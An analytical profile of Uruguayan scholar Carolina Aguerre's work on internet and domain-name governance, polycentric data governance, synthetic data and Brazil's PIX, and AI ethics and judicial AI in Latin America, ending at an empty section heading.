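# Carolina Aguerre on AI and internet governance from Latin America

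## Her career and her research on internet governance

Carolina Aguerre is a Uruguayan social scientist who studies how rules for the internet, digital data and artificial intelligence are made and who has a say in them. She trained in communication and the social sciences and is an associate professor at the Universidad Católica del Uruguay. For five years she also ran a regional association of the organisations she was studying.

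### The domain name system and the multistakeholder model

Governance covers the rules that order a field and the processes for making them, whether they come from states, companies, technical bodies or informal practice. Internet governance is the making of rules, standards and policies for the internet, including its names, numbers, protocols (the technical conventions that let machines exchange data) and uses.

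The domain name system is the usual example, and it is where Aguerre began. Every computer reachable over the internet has a numerical address, but people prefer names, so the system pairs each name with a number. No two holders can have the same name, so somebody has to keep the master list. Aguerre told Kweksilber in *Entrevista a Carolina Aguerre* (2012) that until the mid-1990s this was largely Jon Postel, a professor at the University of Southern California. The United States government then began reforming the arrangement, and in 1998 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, took over.

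The last part of a domain name is its top-level domain. Some top-level domains belong to countries (.uy is Uruguay's and .br is Brazil's), and others, such as .com and .org, are generic. A registry keeps the database for a top-level domain, and registrars sell names in it to the public. ICANN regulates the generic domains, while the country registries largely set their own policies. Much therefore depends on decisions that no parliament makes, such as which top-level domains exist, who may run them and what happens when two parties want the same name.

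ICANN makes policy through a multistakeholder process, in which governments, companies, civil society, academics and engineers all take part. The main alternative is a multilateral process, in which states negotiate and each government speaks for everyone else in its country. Aguerre traces the preference for wide participation in internet governance to the network's origins. Researchers built the internet with public money but little direction from governments, and they designed it without a single centre whose loss would disable the whole network. Critics of the multistakeholder model object that bringing all these groups into one process hides how unequal they are.

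The same dispute recurs in the Internet Governance Forum, which grew out of United Nations summits in Geneva (2003) and Tunis (2005) and has met every year since 2006. The forum can make recommendations but has no power to make decisions. Aguerre told Kweksilber that within two or three years, many governments outside the centre of world politics, as well as civil society groups, had begun to think the forum kept up an appearance of participation while the real decisions were made elsewhere. In 2011 India, Brazil and South Africa proposed a more multilateral model. Aguerre expected states to gain influence and thought ICANN's model at the time was unlikely to last another decade. Her forecast was about half right. ICANN was still regulating generic domains in 2023 and preparing to add more, though by then authorities in the United States, the European Union and China had all begun to regulate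 digital markets.

### From the registries to the university

When she gave that interview, Aguerre had just joined the forum's Multistakeholder Advisory Group, 56 people who draw up its programme. The Internet Governance Forum lists her as a member of the group from 2012 to 2014 and as general manager of LACTLD from 2011 to 2016. LACTLD (Latin American and Caribbean Top Level Domains) is the association of the region's country-code registries. During her time there, it mostly worked on building capacity through workshops for registry staff, comparative research, and tracking international meetings.

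In her doctorate, which the University of Buenos Aires awarded in 2015, she set out to explain why countries build such different organisations to run those registries when the technology is the same everywhere. Brazil managed .br through a committee with seats for government, business and civil society. Argentina kept .ar inside its foreign ministry until shortly before the 2012 interview. Her provisional answer was that national politics and a country's past regulation of technology and media make some forms of registry more likely than others.

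Aguerre's profile at the Universidad Católica del Uruguay describes the same interest more generally. She combines social studies of science and technology, which examine how people and organisations shape technical systems, with institutionalism, the study of how rules and organisations form and persist. She asks what actors do with technical standards, coordinating bodies, policy organisations and physical infrastructure that "emerge primarily in the North" when they adopt them locally. The North's counterpart, the Global South, refers to the countries of Latin America, Africa and much of Asia, grouped by their weaker position in the world economy and in global rule-making more than by latitude. Aguerre told Kweksilber that she was most interested in countries that have little influence over global decisions but still want some autonomy in their own.

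Her years in the job seem to have given her a practical view of participation. In 2014 the United States announced that it would hand control of the IANA functions, the central administration of internet names and numbers, to the international community. In LACNIC's *Carolina Aguerre (LACTLD)* (2014), an interview for the region's internet address registry, she called this "an historic opportunity" but said the groups concerned would need motivation, institutional support and resources to take part effectively. Without these, she expected little effect on how decisions about the internet's core were made.

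Scholars who had been following the United Nations process founded the Global Internet Governance Academic Network, or GigaNet, in 2006 to establish internet governance as a field of study. Volunteers run the network, which holds a symposium each year on the day before the Internet Governance Forum opens. Aguerre presented a paper on the internet communities of Argentina and Brazil at the sixth symposium, in September 2011. She is not on GigaNet's current eight-member steering committee. The network aims to bring in more scholars from the Global South, but progress is evidently slow, as GigaNet's *2025 Symposium Program Announced* (2025) includes two panels made up of Europeans. The network's scope has also widened from names and addresses to platforms, big data and the geopolitics of technology, and Aguerre's research has widened in much the same way.

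Since 2017 she has directed the Diploma in Internet Governance, a course for scholars and practitioners from Latin America and the Caribbean. In 2020 and 2021 she was a fellow at the Centre for Global Cooperation Research in Duisburg, Germany. She joined UNESCO's expert group on the ethics of AI in 2020 and co-edited a book on data governance published in 2024.

### Mapping the region

In their 2015 paper *Internet Policy Formation in Latin America*, Aguerre and Galperin examine the links between national, regional and global policy. They start from the observation that internet governance was a relatively obscure item on most Latin American technology agendas until mid-2013, when revelations about mass surveillance of internet communications changed the debate.

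Meanwhile, the region's internet governance institutions had been growing. In the United Nations University's *Internet Governance in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2023), Carlos Fonseca dates Brazil's steering committee to 1995 and the regional Internet Governance Forum to 2008, and counts 21 national initiatives under the forum's framework since 2014. Aguerre, Canabarro and colleagues collected information on such initiatives in a public online tool for *Mapeo de las Iniciativas de Gobernanza de Internet Nacionales en América Latina* (2018). GISWatch's *The national IGF landscape in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2017) reported that half of the region's people still had no internet connection.

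Aguerre's solo contribution to this mapping is *The who, the what and the how*, which the journal *PoliTICs* published in April 2020. It maps the stakeholders, issues, and mechanisms of Latin American internet governance. Fonseca places it, with the 2015 paper, among the works that trace how the region's internet governance evolved.

Fonseca also complains that this literature leaves out regional integration organisations, such as the trade bloc Mercosur and the Andean Community, although several of them have launched digital agendas. (Aguerre had looked at Mercosur and the Pacific Alliance in 2018, but for their policies on digital trade.) The omission matters more in Latin America than it might elsewhere. In the post for the United Nations University, Fonseca argues that multistakeholder dialogue is not generally part of the region's institutional culture, and that some developing countries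 see negotiation between states as a more legitimate way to settle digital questions. If he is right, studying only multistakeholder forums would miss a good part of internet governance.

### Concentration in the domain name market

In 2012 ICANN opened the domain name system to new generic top-level domains. It received 1,912 applications and admitted more than 1,200 domains, increasing the supply about fivefold. The official aims were innovation, competition and consumer choice. Many people also hoped for geographic and linguistic diversity, since the existing domains all used the Latin alphabet.

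ICANN loosened another rule at about the same time. From 1998 a registry could not own a registrar, because it might favour its own registrar over competitors. The antitrust division of the US Department of Justice advised keeping the ban, but in 2011 ICANN began to allow such ownership case by case.

Aguerre (2024), in *The legacies of long tail and the unfolding of consolidation and concentration*, examined the market ten years later. The "long tail" is the journalist Chris Anderson's idea that many niche products can together outsell a few popular ones once shelf space costs nothing. Aguerre tested for it by measuring the number of domains on offer, the leaders' share of sales, and how steeply sales fall from the leaders to the rest. Her figures come from ICANN's records, mostly through a data platform of the DNS Research Federation, which also funded the study. She also used company and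 industry reports to track the mergers.

| Generic domains | 2012 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of .com | 78% | 72% | 75% |
| Share of .net | 11% | 6% | 6% |
| Share of .org | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Domains that together hold 99% of names | 5 | not given | 27 |

A tail of small domains did grow, but many hundreds of them share just 1% of the names, while 27 domains hold the other 99%. Demand did not keep up with the supply of endings, which rose fivefold over the decade while the total number of registered names, including those under country domains, rose by about 40%.

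The size of .com's recovery after 2020 is uncertain. Aguerre gives its 2020 share as 72% in one place and 69% in another, so the rebound is either three percentage points or six. It also coincides with a change in her data, from the platform's yearly averages up to 2020 to ICANN's December reports, which she compiled herself, for 2021 and 2022. She judges the difference too small to affect market shares. Some of the rebound is surely real, since industry figures she cites show the new domains losing 9% of their registrations in 2021.

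The concentration is clearer when measured by company. Seven groups control 95% of the generic domain market, and only one of them, Radix, is based outside the United States. Verisign alone has about four fifths of the market through .com and .net. Applicants proposed 66 new geographic domains, in addition to the three that already existed, but no geographic domain was among the thirty largest in 2022.

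Aguerre found the registrars "much more diversified". The twenty largest had 44.3% of the market in 2020, and more of them were Asian or European. This is her weakest comparison, because the two market shares seem to cover different domains. She credits GoDaddy, the largest registrar, with 63.5 million names and nearly 19% of the market, which implies a market of some 334 million names. That is close to the total for generic and country domains together, whereas her 95% for registries covers generic domains alone. The twenty largest registrars' share of generic domains alone might well be higher. CircleID's *The gTLD Registrar Market Is Uniform in Rules, Not in Structure* also suggests a more concentrated market, using new registrations plus incoming transfers as its measure. Seven companies took 51.9% of these, and the bottom half of accredited registrars took 0.028%. Aguerre's own evidence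 on technical services indicates more concentration than her 44.3% does. Three companies supply the platform for about 70% of all accredited registrars, so many apparently separate sellers depend on the same few suppliers.

Aguerre attributes the small effect of so many new domains largely to habit. Businesses treat .com as the default, and it had a lead of nearly three decades. The small registries also struggle to stay in business. Aguerre cites 2015 work by Halvorson and colleagues, in which only half of the new registries had earned enough to cover their application fees. Registries in that position tend to bundle their domains with other services or sell to a larger company, so a policy meant to add competitors ends up creating acquisition targets. She does not blame the looser ownership rule for the leading companies' dominance, which predates it, but she finds that the rule has not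 benefited users or small firms so far. The largest mergers came in 2020 and 2021, too late for her to measure their effects.

Aguerre proposes a political remedy in her article. She calls on ICANN to take "affirmative action" for geographic and linguistic diversity, and suggests making applications less onerous for governments, non-profit organisations and small firms. The data are good evidence that market rules alone have not produced that diversity, but they do less to show that her remedy would work. Cheaper applications bring in more registries, but the small registries' problem since 2012 has been a lack of customers.

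## Governing data without a final authority

Aguerre could address her remedy for the domain name market to ICANN, because ICANN decides which generic domains exist. No single body has comparable authority over digital data. Data governance means the rules and practices that determine who may collect, hold, move and use data. Parliaments, courts, trade negotiators, engineers and the companies that own the servers all make these rules. Aguerre, Campbell-Verduyn and Scholte (2024), in *Global digital data governance*, call this arrangement polycentric, meaning that many partly independent centres of decision govern the field with no single authority above them.

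Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn is a political economist at the University of Groningen, and Jan Aart Scholte studies global governance at Leiden University. They and Aguerre planned the book during her fellowship in Duisburg and recruited contributors from law, computer science, anthropology and several other fields.

### Three meanings of polycentrism

Michael Polanyi introduced the term "polycentricity" in 1951 to explain why cooperation breaks down when one centre tries to direct everything, as in a planned economy. Polanyi was a convinced liberal who preferred systems that organise themselves, such as the practice of science. He did not explain how power and order work in such systems.

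From the 1960s, Vincent and Elinor Ostrom gave the word "polycentric" a more definite meaning. They and the Bloomington School that grew up around their work call an arrangement polycentric when it has several decision-making centres that are independent of each other in law or in fact. They began with local government and later extended the idea to the global environment. Aguerre and colleagues find this helpful but too focused on the participants, because the Ostroms explain an arrangement by the aims and choices of the people and organisations in it and give social structures no force of their own.

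The editors prefer a newer conception, "ordered chaos", which keeps the Ostroms' many centres and adds the structures that order them. These may be norms such as human rights, settled ways of making decisions, or large structures such as capitalism and patriarchy. Many bodies write inconsistent rules about data, but the editors think an observer who considers these structures as well as the participants can predict that most of the rules will suit businesses that profit from data.

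The editors give two reasons for choosing the word "polycentrism". First, it fits the evidence, since the rule-makers are scattered but speak a similar professional language, follow common dress codes and reproduce the same hierarchies. They also think it helps lawyers, sociologists and engineers talk to one another better than rival terms such as "regime complex" and "patchwork" do. The drawback is that both dispersed and concentrated power fit the description, the first as "chaos" and the second as "order", so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. The editors make only modest claims for polycentrism, which they call a set of lenses and not a single theory.

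They write that calling data governance polycentric is "not to say that we normatively endorse this condition", which sets them apart from Polanyi. In their conclusion, they question the old presumption that decentralised government is more democratic, since many of the centres now making rules about data are authoritarian. Scholte made a related point when the editors previewed the book at the Internet Governance Forum in 2022. He thinks internet governance is a mixture of unified and fragmented, though people argue over which it is.

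"Polycentric" also differs from "multistakeholder", which describes a single institution such as ICANN. A polycentric field contains many institutions, only some of them multistakeholder.

### Seven attributes and three ordering forces

In a chapter of her own, Aguerre examines how control over data affects interoperability, the ability of separate networks and systems to exchange data and work together. Systems must be connected and also able to interpret the data they receive. She worries that governments and companies may gradually break up the global internet by restricting or steering data, each for their own reasons.

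She takes seven attributes of polycentric governance that Scholte had identified for internet names and numbers, and applies them to data.

| Attribute | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Transscalar | Data and the problems they raise cross geographical boundaries |
| Transsectoral | States, companies and the technical community all help to make the rules |
| Diffusion | Authority lies scattered across levels and sectors |
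| Fluidity | New organisations, working groups and rules keep appearing |
| Overlapping mandates | Several bodies can claim competence over the same matter |
| Ambiguous hierarchies | No settled ranking determines which body or rule prevails |
| No final arbiter | Nobody can give the last ruling for every kind and use of data |

If a company moves its European customers' records to servers in the United States, the transfer could be a matter for trade negotiators, privacy regulators or human rights bodies. Aguerre discusses the dispute mainly under overlapping mandates and ambiguous hierarchies, but the whole scheme applies to it.

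The records originate with a person in one jurisdiction and end up on a machine in another, so the problem is transscalar. It is also transsectoral, because the company's business depends on the records, states regulate them and engineers maintain the protocols that carry them. In 2013 an Austrian citizen, Maximilian Schrems, complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook was transferring data to the United States despite its alleged part in a mass surveillance programme. The Court of Justice of the European Union restricted such transfers in 2015, and in 2020 it struck down the Privacy Shield, an agreement that had allowed them. This is an example of diffusion, because a private citizen's complaint led a regional court to change what an American company could do. The rules were also fluid, changing repeatedly within seven years.

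The mandates overlap because the Privacy Shield was a trade instrument that the court judged on privacy grounds. The World Trade Organization (WTO) also has a claim to govern data, but its rules predate the internet and its members disagree about how far those rules apply. For example, they disagree about whether a law that makes companies store data within the country breaks WTO obligations.

The hierarchy is ambiguous because people who describe the problem differently would put different institutions in charge. The United States government has supported treating data flows as trade, which would give the WTO the leading role. The European Union keeps privacy out of its trade agreements and decides separately, under its General Data Protection Regulation, whether another country protects personal data adequately. People who treat data flows as a matter of human rights or development would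 choose other bodies, and much of the internet community would choose a multistakeholder forum. There is also no final arbiter. A national agency may make the final decision on data protection at home, but not on research or economic development, and its decisions are hard to enforce abroad.

Norms, practices and underlying structures are the three ordering forces that keep all this from being random. Norms are guiding ideas about what is right that have acquired a force of their own. In this dispute, the norm that networks should interconnect freely conflicts with the norm that states may regulate information that concerns their citizens or security. Practices are what people habitually do, often without thinking about it. UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report 2021* (2021), from the United Nations body for trade and development, describes trade negotiations as mostly closed and internet forums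 as open to participants on an equal footing, so the choice of venue partly determines who is heard. Underlying structures lie deeper than norms and practices. More than 70,000 networks exchange data through common protocols, and many businesses are built on that exchange, so records cross borders unless somebody acts to stop them.

Aguerre concludes that the dispute persists because data serve so many purposes, not because the organisations are badly designed. This usefully corrects the hope that one well-drafted treaty would end it, but her scheme of seven attributes is less helpful for predicting who will win. The attributes are also not independent tests, since she finds them hard to separate and treats the absence of a final arbiter as running through the other six.

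One of Aguerre's shorter cases is the Christchurch Call, a set of 25 commitments against terrorist content online. Governments, platforms and civil society groups agreed on it less than two months after a gunman live-streamed an attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. Aguerre uses it to show how quickly a new centre can form when data spread fast. Another case is QUIC, a protocol that reduces the delay before a data transfer begins. Google started developing it around 2012, and people all over the world were using it through Chrome before the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main engineering body, revised it and made it a standard. Aguerre quotes the network engineer Geoff Huston, who thought its agility meant giving up "broad interoperability".

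Aguerre argues that even internet shutdowns show diffused authority, because governments can order them but cannot make them fully effective. This is her most surprising example, since a shutdown looks like the act of a strong central power. Russia has not managed to stop all data crossing its borders since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, because citizens use encryption and foreign companies outside its reach can ignore its rules. That is true but not enough to support her argument, because a shutdown that skilled users can evade may still silence most people for as long as the government cares about. Aguerre also accepts that states can affect communications more than companies or citizens can.

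### Do a few companies hold the power?

A sceptic could accept all seven attributes and still think they miss the main fact about data, which is that a few companies in two countries hold most of it, along with most of the machines. If so, talk of "many centres" might make the field sound much more open than it is. Aguerre and colleagues report in their introduction that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 65% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, the rented computers on which other organisations store and process data, in early 2023. Google alone had 85% of the search market at the end of 2022. UNCTAD put the combined share of the United States and China at about 90% of the market value of the largest digital platforms in 2021.

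Aguerre concedes much of this. She calls the cloud a clear centralisation of the internet and the counter-example to diffusion. She also notes that China is developing protocols that would give states more control over the network. She writes that economic and political power are "centralizing, rather than diversifying" the ways of governing infrastructure and data. In the book's chapter on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, Campbell-Verduyn similarly reports that enthusiasts set out to disperse power but ended up reproducing its concentration.

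She replies that owning most of the data does not allow the companies to write all the rules. Governments still have the power and the duty to protect national interests and fundamental rights, and they are trying to take control back from the companies. Their control is also limited, because they govern territories and the network crosses borders. In their conclusion, the editors add that diffuse and fluid governance can have steep hierarchies, which several of their contributors found.

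The reply answers the claim that the companies rule alone, since the Schrems cases show a court overriding one of the largest of them. It is much weaker against the milder claim that a few companies and a few governments share most of the power, because even three cloud providers count as several centres. Aguerre sets no threshold at which a field becomes too concentrated to be polycentric, so the label could apply equally to a field with hundreds of effective rule-makers and one with five. Her QUIC case suggests the smaller number, since Google put its protocol into general use before the engineers revised it. Her study of domain names is more exact about concentration because she measured the leaders' shares.

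### A United Nations body for data

UNCTAD concluded from the same disorder, in a 2021 report, that existing international institutions were unfit to govern data worldwide and that a new global framework was "most likely needed", ideally under the United Nations. Its reasons largely concern poorer countries. Many of them supply raw data to foreign platforms and then pay for the analysis made from it. They have little representation where the rules are made, and the growing number of national regulations is especially costly for their small firms.

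Aguerre was one of the experts who gave the report "major substantive inputs". But in her 2024 chapter, she interprets its proposal as a call for "centralization rather than polycentricity" that treats ambiguous hierarchies and overlapping mandates as weaknesses to fix.

She and UNCTAD agree on more than this suggests. Both think it a mistake to regulate data flows purely as trade, and both want governments, companies and civil society involved. She also reads the proposal as going further than it does. UNCTAD (2021) described the new institution as a coordinating body that would complement national policies and leave countries room to differ. Such a body could be one more centre in a polycentric system. Aguerre and her co-editors do not endorse polycentrism, so reducing it is not in itself a flaw in a proposal. She would need to show that the present arrangement serves people better, and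 her chapter does not attempt this. There is some reason to doubt that it does, at least for small states, because every extra forum requires staff, travel and expertise. Aguerre herself warned in 2014, when the United States announced its plan to hand over the IANA functions, that participation needs resources.

The United Nations has so far produced something closer to what she describes than to what UNCTAD wanted. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, member states requested a working group to hold a "multi-stakeholder dialogue", according to the text reproduced in ITU's *Interoperable data governance*. The group can recommend principles and ways to make national systems compatible, but its recommendations are not binding.

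The UN CSTD working group on data governance has 27 state members and 27 from business, civil society, academia and the technical community, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. Latin America and the Caribbean have five of the state seats. Brazil helps lead the work on sharing the benefits of data, and Ecuador helps lead the work on cross-border flows. At the first meeting, in May 2025, the United States argued that data should be governed at the national level and that the group should only share information and build capacity. Members spent most of the first two meetings on their terms of reference. Their work plan listed meetings up to a sixth in April 2026, and UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* lists another session on 4 and 5 November 2026 to prepare the progress report. The search for a common framework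 has therefore added a forum without final authority, which is good evidence for Aguerre's description but little reason to favour the condition she describes.

### Synthetic data seen from Brazil

Aguerre and Campbell-Verduyn have since turned from studying how data move to studying synthetic data, which are generated by a computer program rather than recorded from the world. Usually, a developer trains a model on real records, and the model then produces new records with similar statistical patterns. A bank could, for example, use synthetic payment records to test a fraud detector.

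Aguerre wrote *Synthetic Dreams, Real Frictions* with Marc Lenglet and Edemilson Paraná, and the website Bot Populi published it in November 2025. They call synthetic data "fictions", because it represents reality through a model's assumptions, and "frictions", because problems arise when people try to use it in working systems such as finance. The essay opens with a remark that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made to the Financial Times in 2023. Asked about privacy investigations into ChatGPT, he said he was confident that all data would soon be synthetic. Aguerre, Lenglet and Paraná think bold claims like this one draw attention away from harder questions.

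In their view, the promises mainly suit those who want to sell the data or experiment with it. Financial firms hope to test products and simulate risks without exposing customers' records. Institutions in the Global North also recommend synthetic data to the Global South, arguing that artificial records could relieve a "data drought" in poorer countries.

The authors tested that diagnosis on PIX, the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank opened in November 2020. In 2024 it handled more than six billion transactions a month, about three quarters of all financial transactions in the country. Its low fees attracted street traders and small shops, and it gave many Brazilians their first regular contact with formal finance. An official told the authors that the central bank was already using real data for its predictive work. But retirements and disputes over working conditions had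 left it with fewer experts, which made it more vulnerable to fraud and cyberattacks. Financial regulators elsewhere in Latin America also told them that shortages of staff and machine learning skills held them back far more than any shortage of data.

PIX is also relevant to interoperability. Uruguay began accepting it in 2025, and Argentina has shown interest in a link. The essay quotes Otávio Damaso of the central bank as saying that technical problems disappear when the parties want a connection and multiply when they do not. Aguerre's chapter is consistent with his remark, since the obstacles it describes were mostly disagreements about who should control the data.

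The essay lists further risks. Artificial records can still reveal something about the real people behind them, they tend to reproduce the biases of their source in a form that is harder to notice, and generating them uses energy. In *Generating reality and silencing debate*, Helm, Lipp and Pujadas (2024) make a related criticism of the belief that developers can remove social problems from AI by separating its training data from real people. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, is more hopeful. In its report on investment management, it finds the newer generative methods better suited to the complexity of financial data than older simulations, but acknowledges that the industry does not yet use them widely.

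PIX is strong evidence that the "data drought" is not universal, but it is also one of the least likely places to find a drought, because few institutions anywhere record so many payments. Even there, frauds are rare among ordinary transactions, and synthetic data may help to train fraud detectors or test defences, according to the paper. The interviews were with officials and regulators, who already hold real data or can demand them. A university researcher or a small company usually cannot see the central bank's records, and might find an artificial copy useful even in a country with billions of real ones. The PIX case cannot show whether such a copy would protect customers well enough, because the system's managers saw no need for synthetic data.

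## Why ethical principles are not enough to govern AI

Brazil's central bank regulates payments, runs PIX and uses the resulting data to make predictions. Aguerre had already examined this kind of double role in a chapter on state institutions and AI in *Inteligencia artificial y política* (Lazzarini, Quilici and colleagues, 2022), a volume from the training institute of Argentina's Chamber of Deputies. States make rules for AI but are also among its main promoters and users. In the chapter, Aguerre asks why ethics became the leading approach to governing AI and what else governments need.

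### Who is responsible for an AI system

AI has no settled definition, which Aguerre considers a problem for anyone who wants to regulate it. The technology has changed a great deal since researchers coined the term, and it is still changing. She uses the description in UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which covers technologies that process information with models and algorithms, can learn and perform cognitive tasks, and produce results such as predictions and decisions. She calls this a definition with the consensus of 193 states. That is a little generous, since UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) declines to give a single definition because it would have to change with the technology. Legislators have less freedom, because courts need to know which systems a law covers. Defining AI in law is difficult but possible, and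 the European Union did so in its AI Act, as *Inteligencia artificial en la selección de jueces* notes.

Designers, developers, users, and suppliers of software and equipment also all have a part in each AI system, and Aguerre argues that there is no single point of control, "the famous kill switch". A government could stop people in a region from using AI by shutting down the electricity grid, but that would shut down nearly everything else too. Her argument is truer of AI in general than of particular products, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer at once. It does apply to a model that thousands of people have downloaded, because nobody can recall all the copies.

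The remark refers to the number of parties involved, not to loss of control of advanced AI. Aguerre's chapter does not discuss that or catastrophic risk. According to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, the region's mainstream debate is about bias, labour, surveillance, data extraction and dependence on models built elsewhere.

The ethical debate about AI began in the 1960s with the question of whether a machine that causes an accident is to blame for it. Aguerre answers that a person or company is always responsible, and she finds the same view in recent legislation. Because so many parties are involved, each can blame another, so she wants an identifiable entity with legal personality to be responsible for the whole system, even if subcontractors did some of the work.

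This rules out the excuse that the algorithm decided, but Aguerre does not explain how to choose between several legal persons who could be responsible. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool from a local firm, which built it on a foreign company's model, and the tool misses a tumour. The hospital, the firm and the foreign company are all legal persons, so her principle could apply to any of them. The EU's AI Act divides duties between "providers", who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and "deployers", who use it professionally. A court would need rules of this kind to apply Aguerre's principle.

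### Worries about knowledge and worries about justice

Aguerre draws on existing literature to separate two kinds of ethical problem. The first concerns knowledge, because the evidence behind a system's output may be inconclusive, impossible to check or wrong. Checking a large database takes a lot of work, and often nobody does it. She thinks people overlook this because they assume that anything based on data must be scientific. The second concerns justice, because results can disadvantage people for their gender, race, ethnicity or income. People already have these prejudices, but AI amplifies them. She also mentions traceability, since people often cannot reconstruct how a "black box" system reached its result.

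Problems of knowledge and problems of justice need different remedies. Cleaner records may solve the first without solving the second. If police have always patrolled poor districts more heavily, a system that predicts arrests from past arrests could be quite accurate and still unfair, and better data would make it more accurate but not fairer.

The nearly seventy sets of principles that governments, companies and other organisations published between 2014 and 2019 address both kinds of worry. Aguerre lists their common themes:

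- fairness and non-discrimination
- human values
- professional responsibility
- human control of technology
- transparency and explainability
- safety
- accountability
- privacy

These principles are hard to object to, but they are not enough when AI affects particular people, for example when a driverless car kills someone or a system decides who gets health insurance or a job. An applicant who is rejected and has only a principle of fairness to rely on doesn't know where to appeal, and no one is obliged to reply.

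Aguerre thinks ethics needs support from human rights, data governance and attention to power. Human rights are the most useful addition, because they already exist in law and Latin America has its own instruments for them. On data governance, she regards a law protecting personal data as the bare minimum and wants governments to plan for how data will be used as well as protected. Her discussion of power is less developed. She describes the contest between the United States, China and Europe over digital technology and says no account of AI governance can ignore it, but she offers smaller countries little advice beyond building up their ability to regulate.

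### UNESCO's Recommendation

In 2020 Aguerre joined the UNESCO expert group that drafted the Recommendation, so she knows the case for principles firsthand. UNESCO (2021) describes the group as 24 independent experts from all its regions. They worked online from March 2020 because of the pandemic and finished a first version in May. Consultations that summer drew more than 50,000 comments through over 800 online responses, regional meetings and public workshops. The experts revised their text by early September and passed it to governments, which negotiated over it in 2021. According to UNESCO, 193 member states adopted the Recommendation by acclamation that November. Because so many people worked on the text, it should not be read as a statement of Aguerre's own views.

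The Recommendation sets out values and principles, then areas in which governments should act. The experts' draft covered the whole life of an AI system, from research to disposal, and proposed a basis for ethical impact assessments, which examine how a system may affect people and society. Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* reports that the adopted text calls for bans on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Aguerre particularly values the Recommendation's attention to the environment. She cites Google's statement at the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow that developing one algorithm had taken 10,000 computers three days.

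She also writes that a state that ratifies the document commits itself to making policy, but states do not ratify a UNESCO recommendation, because it is not a treaty, and the commitment is political. The commitment is also incomplete, because the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, was not a UNESCO member in 2021 and so took part in that year's negotiations only as an observer.

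Despite Aguerre's criticism, principles have advantages. Legislation is slow, and the expert group argued that ethical values give guidance where the law is unclear or does not yet exist. Shared principles may also help countries write compatible laws. The group added that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". These countries have more say in a document negotiated by nearly every state than in a company's code of conduct.

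A non-binding text such as UNESCO's Recommendation can still lead to practical work. UNESCO has a method for assessing how ready a country is for AI, and Aguerre applied it to Uruguay's AI strategy in 2024, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Carolina Inés Aguerre Regusci*. She was already involved as a UNESCO consultant in 2023, when the government was revising the strategy. At a round table recorded in the Government of Uruguay's *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"* (2023), Virginia Pardo of Agesic, the country's digital government agency, counted support for the Recommendation among the signs that Uruguay could be trusted on AI. Such support can improve a government's reputation even before the government has changed very much.

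### Judges and the state's own data

Aguerre argues that the state is generally the largest producer and manager of data in Latin America, since the region has no companies like those of Silicon Valley or China. The comparison is among local institutions, as foreign platforms also hold a great deal of data about Latin Americans. Holding so much data makes the state's double role more delicate, because a government that is supposed to protect citizens from harmful algorithms is also tempted to use them on its own records to save time and money.

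Those with the most data may still be unable to use it well. Derechos Digitales (2025), a Latin American digital rights organisation, reports that the region's states struggle with fragmented databases, incompatible computer systems and agencies that have no common language for their data. These are concerns about knowledge in Aguerre's sense, and they arise before anyone trains a model.

Courts are Aguerre's main example. They produce huge amounts of text, have long delays, and make decisions that can take away people's property or freedom. From 2020 to 2021 she directed a study of five countries, *Preparación del sector judicial para la Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina*, published by the Center for Technology and Society (CETyS) at the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina. National research teams applied a common framework of six dimensions and more than fifty indicators, on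 topics such as digital case files, staff skills, existing projects and rules on responsibility.

The teams found AI in use only in Argentina and Colombia. Argentina had at least four projects, all in the city of Buenos Aires, the country's richest district. Three removed personal details from court documents. The fourth, Prometea, belonged to the public prosecutor's office and added machine learning to older case-management software. Colombia had gone further. Its Constitutional Court used a system called Pretoria to help sort and select *tutelas*, petitions asking judges to protect the petitioners' constitutional rights. Its national prosecutor's office used another system to connect related criminal cases. Mexico had no AI in its courts, while the judiciaries of Chile and Uruguay had agreements with universities that might lead to its use.

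None of the five countries had a law specifically on AI or an AI strategy for the courts. The national reports nevertheless all favoured automating routine tasks that require no interpretation, and held that human beings must remain responsible for decisions. They said that judges' roles would change, but that machines would not replace them. Aguerre's 2022 chapter likewise reports that the region was not moving towards robot judges. It adds that courts were increasingly using AI to answer users' questions about their cases.

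Pretoria does not decide anybody's case, but it helps select petitions and so can influence which ones get the judges' attention. This makes the line between helping judges and deciding for them less clear than it sounds. Aguerre's rule about responsibility identifies who must answer for the choice, but it does not ensure that anyone has checked how the program sorted the petitions.

Chatbots have since weakened another assumption behind the study. The early projects had all depended on alliances, for instance between a court and a university or a technology cooperative. Alexis Bustos Frati, who co-directed the research with Aguerre, points out in the Universidad de San Andrés' *Generative AI and responsible digital transformation in the judicial public sector* that an official can now use a language model without any such partners. Commentators had already described uses of ChatGPT in courts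 in Colombia, Peru and Mexico. The alliances had provided discussion and shared standards as well as technology, so she fears that officials will now improvise alone. Among other remedies, she proposes ethical guidelines suited to the work of courts. This is a good practical argument for principles, because a court can issue guidelines to its staff long before a legislature agrees on a law.

By 2026 the matter was more urgent. *Gobernar la inteligencia artificial en la Justicia* (Böhmer, Guillen and Zamarreño, 2026) describes tools that Argentine courts already use or could use to search, organise and anonymise documents, and to help draft them. Its publisher, the Argentine policy institute CIPPEC (2026), has also compared experience in Europe, Canada, Brazil and Chile for the council that administers Argentina's federal courts. It lists traceability and human supervision among the difficulties.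 A judge who signs a machine's draft is legally responsible for it, but a rule about responsibility cannot settle whether she has weighed the case herself.

### The EU's AI Act and Latin America's capacity to regulate

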